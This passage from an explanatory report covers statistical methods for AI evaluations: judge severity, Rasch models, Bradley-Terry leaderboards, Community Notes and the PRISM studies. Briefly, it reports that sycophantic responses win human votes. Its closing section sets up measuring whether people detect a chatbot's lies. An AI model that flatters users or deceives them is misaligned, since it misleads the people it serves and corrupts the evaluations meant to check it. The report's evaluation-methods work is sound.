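A mixed model also can't correct for strict or lenient judges when each system had its own judges. It leaves the difference between the systems' average scores unchanged and widens the standard error to allow for luck in the choice of judges, which is still an improvement on a naive analysis.

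### Scores as ordered categories

The methods so far treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 6 to 7. Judges may not use the scale that way, and many will give a 6 readily but save the 7 for something flawless. An ordinal model doesn't require equal steps. It treats a judge's impression as a point on a continuous line, which cut-points divide into the available scores. The program estimates the cut-points from the data, together with the systems' qualities and the judges' severities.

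Howcroft and Rieser tested whether ordinal models detect differences between systems better than linear models do. They fitted ordinal models to several sets of real ratings of computer-generated text, then used the results to simulate experiments with a known difference between two systems. The ordinal model always did better than the linear one at detecting the difference. With 50 items it was about as likely to detect a difference as the linear model was with 100. However, the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model, which favours the ordinal analysis. Its advantage is probably smaller with real ratings, though it takes little more effort to run.

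*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a general version of this adjustment for evaluations with both human and machine judges. Its model starts with a term for each judge and a term for each system, then adds a term for every combination of the two, which shows whether a judge favours a particular system. The fitted model can also simulate how well the judges would have agreed if they had all been equally strict. This separates disagreement caused by differences in strictness from disagreement about the answers. The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method rather than how real judges behave.

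### The many-facet Rasch model

Examination boards have long used a related model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Its "facets" are the things that affect a rating, such as the output, the criterion and the judge. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish write it as

log(P<sub>k</sub> / P<sub>k−1</sub>) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold<sub>k</sub>

P<sub>k</sub> is the probability that a judge gives score k, and P<sub>k−1</sub> is the probability of the next score down. Quality is a property of the output. Criterion difficulty is included because a high score may be harder to earn for completeness than for grammar. Each threshold is the difficulty of moving up to score k from the one below. All the terms are in logits, the unit of log odds.

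With only two scores, "poor" and "good", there is one threshold. Suppose the threshold and the criterion difficulty are both zero, and an answer has a quality of 1 logit. For a judge of average severity (zero), the log odds of "good" are 1, so the odds are e¹ = 2.72 to 1 and the probability is 2.72/3.72 = 73%. For a judge one logit stricter, the log odds are 1 − 1 = 0 and the probability is 50%.

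One logit does not always cost 23 percentage points. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict one both rate answers from a better chatbot, A, and a worse one, B:

| Judge's severity | Chance of "good" for A (quality 2) | Chance of "good" for B (quality 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lenient) | 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| +1 (strict) | 73% | 50% | 23 points |

The lenient judge gives nearly everything a high score, which leaves little room to show a preference for A. Subtracting a constant from this judge's scores would correct their overall level but not the reduced gap between systems. The Rasch model accounts for both effects with a single severity parameter.

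On longer scales, the thresholds measure how each judge uses the scale. For example, two equally severe judges might rate on a 3-point scale, the first with thresholds at −1 and +1 and the second with thresholds at −3 and +3. The second judge needs much stronger evidence to give a rating other than the middle one.

| | Thresholds −1 and +1 | Thresholds −3 and +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 2 for an output of quality 0 | 58% | 91% |
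| Average score for quality 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average score for quality 1 | 2.40 | 2.10 |

An improvement of one logit raises the first judge's average by 0.40 and the second's by only 0.10. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore give each judge a separate set of thresholds and use the standard deviation of those thresholds as an index. A large value indicates a judge who keeps to the middle of the scale, and a small value indicates one who jumps to the extremes. Estimating the thresholds requires many ratings per judge, because some scores will be rare.

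The model makes the strong assumptions that quality is a single dimension and that each judge is equally strict with all systems, so it leaves out a judge's taste unless the analyst adds a term for it. It also assumes that, apart from differences in thresholds, all judges follow quality equally closely, so a careless judge's ratings count as much as a careful one's. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that analysts in the Rasch tradition take a poor fit as information that something is wrong with the judges, the questions or the idea of a single quality. They don't keep adding terms to make the model fit.

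### Fit and halo

To measure fit, an analyst compares each rating with the one the model predicts. If the model predicts that a judge will rate an answer 6.1, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the judge gives it 3, the standardised residual is (3 − 6.1)/0.8 = −3.9. The average of a judge's squared residuals, called the outfit statistic, should be about 1. A much higher value suggests an erratic judge or one with unusual standards, while a much lower one suggests ratings that are too predictable, such as a 5 for everything. A second statistic, infit, gives less weight to isolated unexpected ratings.

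A Rasch model can fit the data well overall and still make large errors in predicting single ratings. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one to the ratings of the eight human judges of SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries. The standardised residuals had a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 1.015, very close to the expected 0 and 1, but the typical prediction was off by 0.89 points on a 5-point scale.

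Fit statistics can also miss halo, a judge's tendency to let a general impression affect every criterion. A judge who enjoys a chatbot's friendly tone may rate its accuracy higher without checking any facts. The model treats an answer's ratings on four criteria as independent. If halo makes the ratings' errors correlate at 0.5, the four ratings provide only as much information as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent ratings, and the model's standard errors will be too small.

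Analysts look for halo by checking whether a judge's residuals on different criteria rise and fall together. This correlation is hard to interpret alone because it depends on which other raters are in the statistical model. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found residual correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 for trained human essay markers when the model included only their own scores. Adding language models' scores of the same essays raised the human markers' correlations to between 0.36 and 0.59. A more direct approach is to prevent halo by collecting scores for each criterion separately. For six language models that marked essays, asking for each criterion in a separate request cut the median residual correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. People might also benefit from rating accuracy in one pass and style in another, although this takes longer.

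### Did strict judges hide the best summariser?

The most detailed attempt to apply the Rasch model to human ratings of AI systems concerns summaries that OpenAI evaluated in 2020. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes models that OpenAI trained on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. To test whether the skill carried over to news articles, the researchers paid trained judges to rate the models' summaries of them from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The instructions defined scores of 1, 4 and 7 for each criterion, and a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy.

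Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed 6,312 of these ratings, from 15 judges and 639 articles. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, the human-written reference summaries, and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences. Only 371 summaries had ratings from two or more judges. Quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size, was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute these low figures partly to the large number of 7s, which left little variation in the ratings.

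Most judges' severities were close to zero. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, while Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly strict. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale and had widely spread thresholds for many of the sources.

By raw average, T5, trained on news summaries, was the best model. Another model trained on news came second, and the larger of the main models trained on human feedback came third. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a Rasch-type model without terms for judges, the larger human-feedback model moved up to second. When they added severities and thresholds for each judge, the larger human-feedback model and a smaller one both overtook T5 and the human-written summaries. They conclude that raw scores misrepresent the systems' relative standing, and that some systems looked strong only because lenient judges had scored them.

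The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the analysis used a separate Rasch model for each of the 19 sources. A Rasch model determines only differences, so adding one logit to every output's quality and every judge's severity leaves its predictions unchanged. The analyst must therefore fix the zero point, usually by setting the judges' average severity to zero. Each of the 19 models has its own zero point, and the paper does not explain how they were aligned.

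Suppose two sources are equally good, at 1 logit, but the second one's judges are all one logit stricter. If each model sets its own judges' average severity to zero, the first source gets a quality of 1 and the second a quality of 0. The adjustment removes differences in severity between judges of the same source, but not between the two panels. Comparing the 19 results therefore assumes that the panels were equally severe, even though the model was supposed to correct for differences in severity. If each model instead set the average quality of its own summaries to zero, the averages could not be compared at all.

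The panels were probably about equally severe, since most judges rated all 19 summaries of each article they received. If so, severity also cancels out of the raw averages, and strict judges can't be the main reason the ranking changed. Severity could still matter if ratings from the other judges were concentrated in a few sources.

Other features of the analysis may explain the change. The first step happened before the statistical model included judges, so it must come from converting scores to logits or from another difference in how the two analyses handled the ratings. Logits stretch the top of the scale, which can favour a source with many near-perfect summaries and some poor ones over a source that is consistently good. Estimating a judge's severity separately for each source also mixes severity with taste, because a judge who dislikes one model's terse style appears severe only in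 that model's analysis.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish probably could not estimate a joint model of the 19 sources because each summary comes from only one source. Adding a logit to a source's term and subtracting one from the quality of each of its summaries leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, so the data can't determine both. If so, a simple remedy is to leave out the source term, fit one model to all the summaries with a single severity per judge, and then average the estimated qualities by source. A mixed model could instead treat each summary's quality as a random deviation from its source's average. The judges' assignments should overlap enough for either approach.

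Summary length also complicates the comparison. The human-feedback models wrote summaries about half as long as those of the models trained on news. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the larger human-feedback model already scored above the human-written summaries when the company controlled for length. This matches part of the adjusted ranking but does not confirm it, because the Rasch models contained no term for length.

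The diagnosis of Rater 10 is more convincing than the new ranking. The same pattern appeared in many of the separate models, and a plain chart of the rater's scores also looks different from most other raters' charts. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their study a proof of concept, and it supports using such models to find judges who need more training.

### Language models as judges

Language models used as judges also tend to be strict or lenient, and Rasch models can measure this tendency in the same units as for human judges. Replacing people with a language model therefore doesn't avoid the problem, though some evaluators hope it will because a model doesn't get tired or hold grudges.

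Sachdeva and Boudol used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness on ten questions. They first estimated the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question from the human ratings. They then held these values fixed and estimated the severities of nine language models that had answered the same questions about 70 of the comments. All nine flagged hateful features more readily than the median person did. Their severities also differed, with a gap of 1.09 logits between GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B. With a gap of that size, if GPT-5.4 has a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers, Llama has a 75% chance.

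On a scale that works properly, each threshold is higher than the last. The models' thresholds were also out of order for the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, so some intermediate answers were never the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The models still agreed well with each other about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, so an agreement check would not have revealed the problem.

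Circumstances that should not matter also affected the models. Reversing the order of the questions made most of them less likely to flag comments, and the effect was significant for the four least capable. For one of these, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by nearly half. The models' strictness also depended on whom a comment targeted. In 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level. All nine models more readily flagged comments about Muslims. If the same kind of interaction occurs when models judge chatbots, it amounts to a preference for some chatbots over others.

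These models were rating human comments, but Sunkavalli found similar differences when 12 language models marked 977 essays that Brazilian students wrote as practice for a university entrance exam. The models' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 below, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, because constant differences don't affect a correlation. On four sets of English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15–33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%. But trained markers are an unusually demanding comparison. The three judges of the emoji benchmark differed by 37% of their scale.

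Replacing people with a language model has some advantages. One model can rate every output of every system, so its severity cancels out of a ranking, and evaluators can easily have it repeat a rating. But the evaluation then depends on a single judge's preferences, and repeated ratings don't average those out. For nine of Sunkavalli's 12 models, one marking was already reproducible enough by the usual standard, and repetition would have made their marks steadier but not more accurate.

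Severity becomes a problem again whenever a score has to pass a threshold or the judge model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same essays 133 fewer points than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that upgraded its judge between two product tests could mistake such a drop for a decline in its product.

Evaluators can correct a model's severity by comparing its marks with people's marks for a sample of outputs. Using a sample of 100 essays, Sunkavalli reduced the models' typical error from 191 points to 160, and a correction that also adjusted the spread of the marks reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because it came from disagreement about particular essays. Before the correction, one of the strictest models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged by the human reference. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10%, but it also wrongly passed 16%.

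Models can also match people's overall ranking while struggling with different cases. Cong and colleagues compared SummEval's three experts with seven of the larger models they tested. The two groups' estimates of the summaries' quality had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the correlation was only 0.09 for how far their ratings departed from the Rasch model's predictions in each case. In the full panels, the models had more trouble judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, while people had more trouble judging whether it was coherent.

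An evaluator who uses a model as a judge also has to measure how strict or lenient the model is. If the score is supposed to represent people, this requires human ratings. The evaluator can use fewer human judges, but their own severity then affects the calibration.

### Checks on an adjusted score

Before looking at any adjusted ranking, an evaluator who has inherited the ratings should confirm that the judges' assignments connect all the systems.

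The next check is to average the residuals for each combination of judge and system. The earlier table of four judges and three chatbots gives these values after subtracting the effects of judge and system:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Judge 2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Judge 3 | +0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Judge 4 | −0.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

Judge 3 seems to favour A over C, and Judge 2 the reverse. If each average covers 50 prompts and single ratings have an error variance of 1, chance alone would move an average by about 0.14, so none of these values is remarkable. But a value of 0.8 would show that the judge is not equally strict with all systems, and the analyst should then add judge-by-system terms and report a wider margin of error for the ranking. Correcting the judge's scores for that system would be wrong if the evaluation is meant to represent a population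 of users, because some of those users presumably share the judge's taste.

Severity may also change during a project, though the models above treat it as constant. OpenAI checked for this when collecting comparisons to train its summarisers by including comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often judges preferred the baseline would have suggested that their standards were changing, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the rate stayed roughly constant.

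Finally, the evaluator should publish the unadjusted results next to the adjusted ones and explain the difference. Logits mean little to most readers, so it helps to convert the adjusted qualities back into the average rating a typical judge would give. If A leads B by 0.4 points before adjustment and 0.1 afterwards, the judges who rated A should be about 0.3 points more lenient, on average, than those who rated B. If they were equally lenient, something other than severity has changed the result. This calculation would have settled much of the doubt about the OpenAI summaries.

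To count as evidence, a change in ranking also has to be larger than chance would produce. Sunkavalli tested whether correcting for severity would change which language model agreed best with human markers. He estimated the corrections from one half of the essays and applied them to the other. Sixteen pairs of models changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale. Randomly shuffling the corrections among the models gave a significance threshold of 0.107, so none of the reversals was significant. Someone comparing chatbots can do the same by shuffling the severity estimates among the judges, adjusting the scores again and recording how far the ranking moves. If the shuffled estimates move the ranking as much as the real ones do, the adjusted ranking is no more trustworthy than the raw one.

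## Comparing helpfulness from preference votes when tastes differ

Public leaderboards avoid the problem of strict and lenient judges by collecting votes instead of scores. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known of them, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed language models, and votes for the better answer or calls a tie. As in other side-by-side designs, the visitor's severity cancels out because it applies equally to both answers, but the visitor's tastes and habits still influence the vote.

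### From votes to ratings

Most leaderboards turn votes into ratings with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(quality of A − quality of B)</sup>)

Quality is measured in logits, as in the Rasch model. Two equal systems each win half the votes, while a system that leads by 1 logit wins 73% and one that leads by 2 wins 88%. A program finds the quality ratings that make the observed votes most probable, so it can also rank systems that were never compared directly but faced the same opponents.

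The zero point is again arbitrary. Chatbot Arena set the rating of one model, Mixtral, at 1,114 and rated the others relative to it (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). The site counted a clear vote as two wins for the preferred model and a tie as one win for each model, so judges who often call ties pull the ratings closer together.

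For a single judge, the log odds of choosing A over B are roughly

discrimination × [(quality of A − severity) − (quality of B − severity)] + taste + position + length

Severity appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The other terms remain. Suppose A is better than B by 1 logit:

| Judge | Log odds of choosing A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 1 | 73% |
| Very strict | 1 | 73% |
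| Prefers B's style by 1 logit | 0 | 50% |
| Favours the left-hand answer by 0.5, A on the left | 1.5 | 82% |
| The same judge, A on the right | 0.5 | 62% |
| Likes long answers, and B's extra length is worth 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Half the usual discrimination | 0.5 | 62% |

Randomising the sides nearly solves the position problem, since the fourth judge chooses A 72% of the time on average. It does not reduce the effect of length, because a wordy system's answers are long whichever side they appear on.

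### Measuring what judges like in common

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, estimate preferences that most judges share, such as a liking for long answers, by letting a system's rating change from one comparison to the next:

rating in this comparison = base rating + shared weight × feature of the answer + adjustment for this system on this kind of task

The feature might be the answer's length or its position on the screen. The feature's weight is the same for all systems, so the program can estimate it from comparisons where the two answers differ in that feature. The method also pulls each weight towards zero unless the votes support a larger value.

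In Chatbot Arena votes, greater length added 41 rating points in an average comparison. Readability added 11 points, formality subtracted 15, and position made a difference of only about 3. The first- and tenth-ranked models were 50 points apart. By the paper's formula, a 50-point lead means winning about 53% of votes, so the top ten were close enough for length to reorder them. When language models were the judges, length added a similar 48 points, but position made a difference of 38.

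The 41 points are the longer answer's average advantage in a comparison. A system gains that much overall only if its answers are longer than its opponents' by the typical margin nearly every time. Some of the advantage may reflect real quality, because a longer answer may explain a step that the shorter one skips. A company that wants to know which chatbot its customers would choose should leave the length effect in, while a researcher who wants to know which one reasons better has grounds to subtract it.

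Polyrating uses the same weights for all judges, so its length weight describes the average voter's taste for length. If half the voters love long answers and half hate them, that weight will be near zero and hide both groups' tastes.

### Giving each judge a discrimination parameter

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, let the judges differ. The name comes from the Elo system for rating chess players, which updates ratings after every game. With chatbots this makes the result depend on the order in which a program reads the votes, so Liu and colleagues first fit all the votes at once, as in the Bradley-Terry model. They then multiply the gap in quality by a number for each judge:

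chance that judge k chooses A = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−d<sub>k</sub> × (quality of A − quality of B)</sup>)

The number d<sub>k</sub> is the judge's discrimination. With a quality gap of 1, a judge with a discrimination of 2.0 picks the better system 88% of the time, and a judge at 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A judge at 0 votes at random, and a judge at −1 picks the better system 27% of the time.

The equation doesn't determine the scale or sign of the qualities and discriminations. Its predictions stay the same if every quality is doubled and every discrimination halved, or if all their signs are reversed, which turns the ranking upside down. When Liu and colleagues ran the program from five random starting points without constraining either, two runs gave one ranking and three gave its exact reverse. They solve this by making the discriminations add up to 1, which assumes that responsible judges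 outweigh the others. With 42 judges, the average discrimination is then 1/42. Multiplying every discrimination by 42 and dividing every quality by 42 brings the average to 1, so a judge at 2.0 has twice the average discrimination and a judge at 0.5 has half.

Liu and colleagues treat judges with negative values as anomalous. They propose that a platform warn or exclude these judges and any below a small positive threshold, and that it pay judges in proportion to their estimated discrimination.

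The am-ELO study tested its method on 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes from 2023, cast by the 42 judges who had at least 50 votes each in a set of 33,000. am-ELO predicted votes slightly better than the same model with equal discriminations for all judges. It had a 75.8% chance of giving a randomly chosen win a higher probability than a randomly chosen loss, compared with 75.0% for the simpler model. In a second test, the researchers corrupted the votes of up to half the judges by randomising them, turning them into ties or reversing them. Using only ties hardly affected any method. In the other cases, am-ELO cut the resulting inconsistency in the rankings to 30% of what the other methods showed. Nearly all the corrupted judges received negative discriminations, and am-ELO's detection of them scored about 90% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

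### When a minority taste looks like error

These tests show that the method finds judges whose votes someone has corrupted. None of the tests included a judge who votes carefully but has different tastes from the other judges. Discrimination in this model measures agreement with the overall ranking, so a judge can score low either because their votes were corrupted or because their tastes differ.

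Suppose ten judges compare a brisk chatbot, A, with a chatty one, B. Seven prefer A and choose it 73% of the time, and three prefer B and choose it 73% of the time, so A wins 59% of all votes. With discriminations scaled to average 1, am-ELO gives each of the seven a value of 2.5 and each of the three a value of −2.5. If the platform excludes the three, A's share rises to 73%. But three people who liked A and always pressed the wrong button would have produced the same votes, so the votes can't show which explanation is right. If seven judges preferred B and three preferred A, the method would flag the three who preferred A.

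Keeping the three judges in the model doesn't make the ratings reflect their opinion either. Each vote moves the ratings in proportion to the judge's discrimination, so when the discrimination is negative, a vote for B counts as evidence for A. Paying judges according to their discrimination would make the problem worse, because it would reward them for guessing what the majority will choose.

Filtering raters is reasonable when there is a correct answer, such as which of two programs runs. When the score should represent users' preferences, an evaluator needs other evidence before removing a rater. A few comparisons in which one answer contains an obvious arithmetic mistake would catch raters who press buttons without reading, but not those who like chat. Repeating some pairs would catch raters who click at random.

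A study of short stories shows how hard it is to separate readers' tastes from the quality of the systems. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology compared 60 pairs of stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason at length, GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, and the other from GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The students chose which story was more authentic, engaging or moving, among other qualities, and which they preferred overall. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, with Krippendorff's alpha averaging 0.070. One reader preferred the reasoning models' stories 80% of the time and another 37%.

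The paper attributes the readers' disagreement to real differences in what they value. For six of the seven readers, overall preference closely followed their verdict on at least one quality, and that quality varied from reader to reader. Random clicking would not produce that pattern. But the readers answered all six questions about a pair together, so a passing first impression could have influenced every answer. Only a second reading, some weeks later, would show whether the preferences last. All seven readers did agree on three pairs, choosing the reasoning model's story in two and rejecting it in one.

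With judges this varied, the findings depend heavily on whether the analysis treats them as a sample, as it should when both judges and items are samples. The study made three comparisons between models on six questions, giving 18 results. Ten were significant when the researchers repeatedly resampled the story pairs, and five were when they resampled the readers instead. A mixed model with terms for both readers and story pairs also gives five, although an earlier version of the paper had counted 11. For overall preference, GPT-5 won 60.0% of votes against GPT-4o at its default setting. It stayed ahead in 99.9% of resamples that varied only the stories, but the mixed model's interval runs from 43% to 78%, which includes an even split.

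Leaving out any one reader changed the overall result by at most 4.1 percentage points, which is reassuring about these seven people but is little evidence of how other readers would vote. An ensemble of language models preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs. By am-ELO's standard, the ensemble could look far more discriminating than any of the students.

### Separating viewpoint from quality in Community Notes

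Community Notes, the system on X that attaches corrections and context to misleading posts, has a different way of treating disagreement. Contributors rate proposed notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = mean + judge intercept + note intercept + judge's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

The judge intercept measures leniency. Someone who finds every note helpful gets a high one, so their approval adds little to any particular note. The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers, and the predicted rating goes up when the judge's and the note's have the same sign and down when the signs differ. The note intercept is the approval that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint, and the system uses it to decide whether to show the note. The program infers all these numbers from the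 ratings, so judges don't have to state their politics. This method is called matrix factorisation because it reconstructs a large table of ratings from a few numbers for each judge and note.

Suppose two camps of equally lenient judges have viewpoints of +1 and −1, the mean is 0.5, and 80% of the people who rate the notes belong to the first camp:

| Note | First camp's average | Second camp's average | Raw average | Note's viewpoint | Note intercept |
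|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Broadly useful | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

The partisan note has the higher raw average because its supporters turned out in greater numbers, but the factorisation ranks the other note first. The factorisation keeps one part of the judge-by-item term from the sum at the start of this report, the part that follows a single line of disagreement.

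That result depends on where zero lies on the viewpoint scale. The table puts it halfway between the camps. If zero were at the average rater, who is at +0.6, the partisan note's intercept would rise to 0.24 and put that note ahead again, although the predicted ratings would be identical. The algorithm fixes the zero point by penalising large values. It penalises intercepts more heavily than viewpoints, so it attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. "Quality" here therefore means approval across the main divide, a target that has to be chosen because the ratings alone don't determine it. A true note that one camp hates will score badly, and a fault that both camps like, such as a confident tone, will not count against a note.

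Community Notes contributors now also rate notes written by AI. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes tools for AI writers, with human contributors still deciding which notes appear.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field trial of one AI writer, found that 13.07% of the AI's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.02% of human notes. But only 1.12% of the AI's notes were rated unhelpful, compared with 4.13% of human notes, and the average helpfulness scores were almost equal, at 0.25 for the AI and 0.24 for humans. The AI's notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. That could leave more of them rated neither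 helpful nor unhelpful, so the gap in "helpful" notes is weak evidence that people write better ones. The AI also had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers, which is compatible with its lower overall rate if the most successful people write a large share of the notes.

A leaderboard could borrow the idea. In a vote between two chatbots the judge intercept cancels, leaving

log odds of choosing A = (quality of A − quality of B) + judge's viewpoint × (style of A − style of B)

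In the example of the brisk and chatty chatbots, the program would then assign the three dissenters an opposite viewpoint instead of a negative discrimination. But it could not separate style from quality with only two chatbots, so each judge would need to vote on many systems. Few arena visitors do. Liu and colleagues started with 33,000 votes from 13,000 internet addresses, about 2.5 votes per address.

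### How the ranking depends on who votes

The PRISM dataset, from late 2023, recorded much more about its judges. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening prompt, rated up to four models' responses on a sliding scale, and continued with their favourite. To rank the models, the researchers converted the ratings into wins and losses within each conversation, which removed differences in how harshly people rated.

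The ranking changed with who was rating and what they talked about. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than overall. A small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, another small model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since random samples of 100 people also produced noticeably different orders among the top ten. Groups also chose somewhat different topics, so differences between countries can partly come from differences in prompts.

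Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a panel choose one model for everyone. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Panels drawn from a single group, such as men, tended to choose models that suited people outside the group less well. In the American sample, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, against 25% by chance, so no choice could have pleased everybody.

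Two years later, 530 of these people returned for an experiment that measured how much individual tastes matter. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they talked to four versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. The first was the standard version. The second had further training on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings. The third had that training plus a component fitted to the person's own ratings, and the fourth received a written description of the person. After one response from each, people chose the individually trained version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the standard version 22.0% and the version with a description 17.7%.

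Fitting the model to each individual added little beyond training on the pooled ratings. After full conversations, the two trained versions differed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and people did not rank either one first significantly more often. This suggests that people share many of the preferences this training can detect, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a single ranking. But the result could understate how much tastes differ, because each person supplied only about 46 ratings and the pooled version could adapt to people indirectly through the kinds of prompts they wrote.

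Much of the taste people shared was a preference for longer responses. Each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, which would raise a 25% chance to 34%. The trained versions wrote longer responses, and adjusting for length reduced their lead substantially, though the individually trained version stayed ahead of the standard one. People also rated more sycophantic conversations higher than others of the same length, so a system can win votes through the kind of flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Position had a smaller effect. People ranked the response in the last of the four positions first 28.6% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position made no difference.

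Even a single person's preference is somewhat noisy. When Kirk and colleagues compared participants' ratings of the four conversations with their own rankings of them, the two agreed on the best model only 68.8% of the time.

### How two votes changed the leader

Huang and colleagues found that deleting two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.003%, was enough to change the leaderboard's leader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites an earlier figure of fewer than ten votes in roughly 60,000, or 0.02%.

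Both votes were unusual because a version of GPT-4 near the top of the table had lost to a model ranked below 40th. In the Bradley-Terry model, a vote pulls on a rating in proportion to the difference between the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the predicted chance of winning. If GPT-4 had a 90% chance of winning, a win would pull its rating up by 0.1 units and a loss would pull it down by 0.9. Deleting the two losses made it swap places with the other leading version of GPT-4.

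Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes, and deleting two at random would almost never change the leader. The result mainly shows that the top two models were practically tied, which is unsurprising for successive versions of one product. In the same check on nearly 110,000 basketball games, deleting only 17 changed the top team. MT-Bench was much more robust, since changing its leader required deleting 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Those votes came from experts judging answers to 80 carefully designed questions. The experts, the questions and a wider gap between the models may all have contributed. No handful of votes would move the 40th model to first place, so a fragile lead doesn't make the whole ranking unreliable.

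### What an open leaderboard can support

An arena's voters choose whether to take part, what prompts to use and how often to vote. If the site picks the two systems without regard to who is voting, and hides the systems' names, only chance can give one system judges more inclined to favor it. A clear lead then supports the claim that the arena's voters tend to prefer one system's answers to another's on their own prompts. Frequent voters have more influence on that result than occasional ones, so the margin of error should be calculated by resampling voters rather than votes.

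The leaderboard doesn't contain the evidence needed to extend the claim to other people or other tasks. When Kirk and colleagues ranked models from Chatbot Arena's votes with the method they had used for PRISM, OpenAI's GPT models did considerably better than they had in PRISM, and open models such as Zephyr did worse. The two sources differed in their people, their prompts and the voters' incentives, so we can't tell from the comparison which was responsible. Reweighting the voters to match a population would address only the difference in people, and Chatbot Arena's data contain too little information about the voters to do that.

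Developers can also affect the table by choosing which scores to publish. Messing reports that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 5 points, the highest rating would be about 10 points too high on average. Rating the winning version again using only new votes would remove that bias.

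A company choosing a chatbot can reasonably use a leaderboard to draw up a shortlist, ignoring small gaps, and then ask its users to compare the shortlisted models on their own work. If each user votes once, about 200 votes are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference. Detecting a 53–47 preference, like the one between the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena, would take about 2,200.

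## Testing whether people can detect an AI system's deception

When people guess whether a chatbot is lying, an evaluator can check each guess against what the system did. Votes for the chatbot people like better can't be checked this way, because people can't be wrong about their own preferences. The most obvious summary of the guesses, the share of the system's lies that people believed, depends on both how well the system deceives and how trusting the people are.

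Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a company's accounts, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not, and two panels both mark each answer "truth" or "lie".

| | Trusting panel | Suspicious panel |
|---|---|---|
| Lies called lies | 30% | 60% |
| Truths called lies | 10% | 31% |
| Lies believed | 70% | 40% |

Deception succeeded 70% of the time with one panel and 40% with the other, although both judged the same answers. The second panel was more suspicious, so it caught twice as many lies but also rejected three times as many truths. A judge who calls everything a lie will catch every lie. If an evaluation includes only lies, evaluators can't distinguish that judge from a perceptive one, so they have to include truthful outputs as well.

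### Sensitivity and criterion

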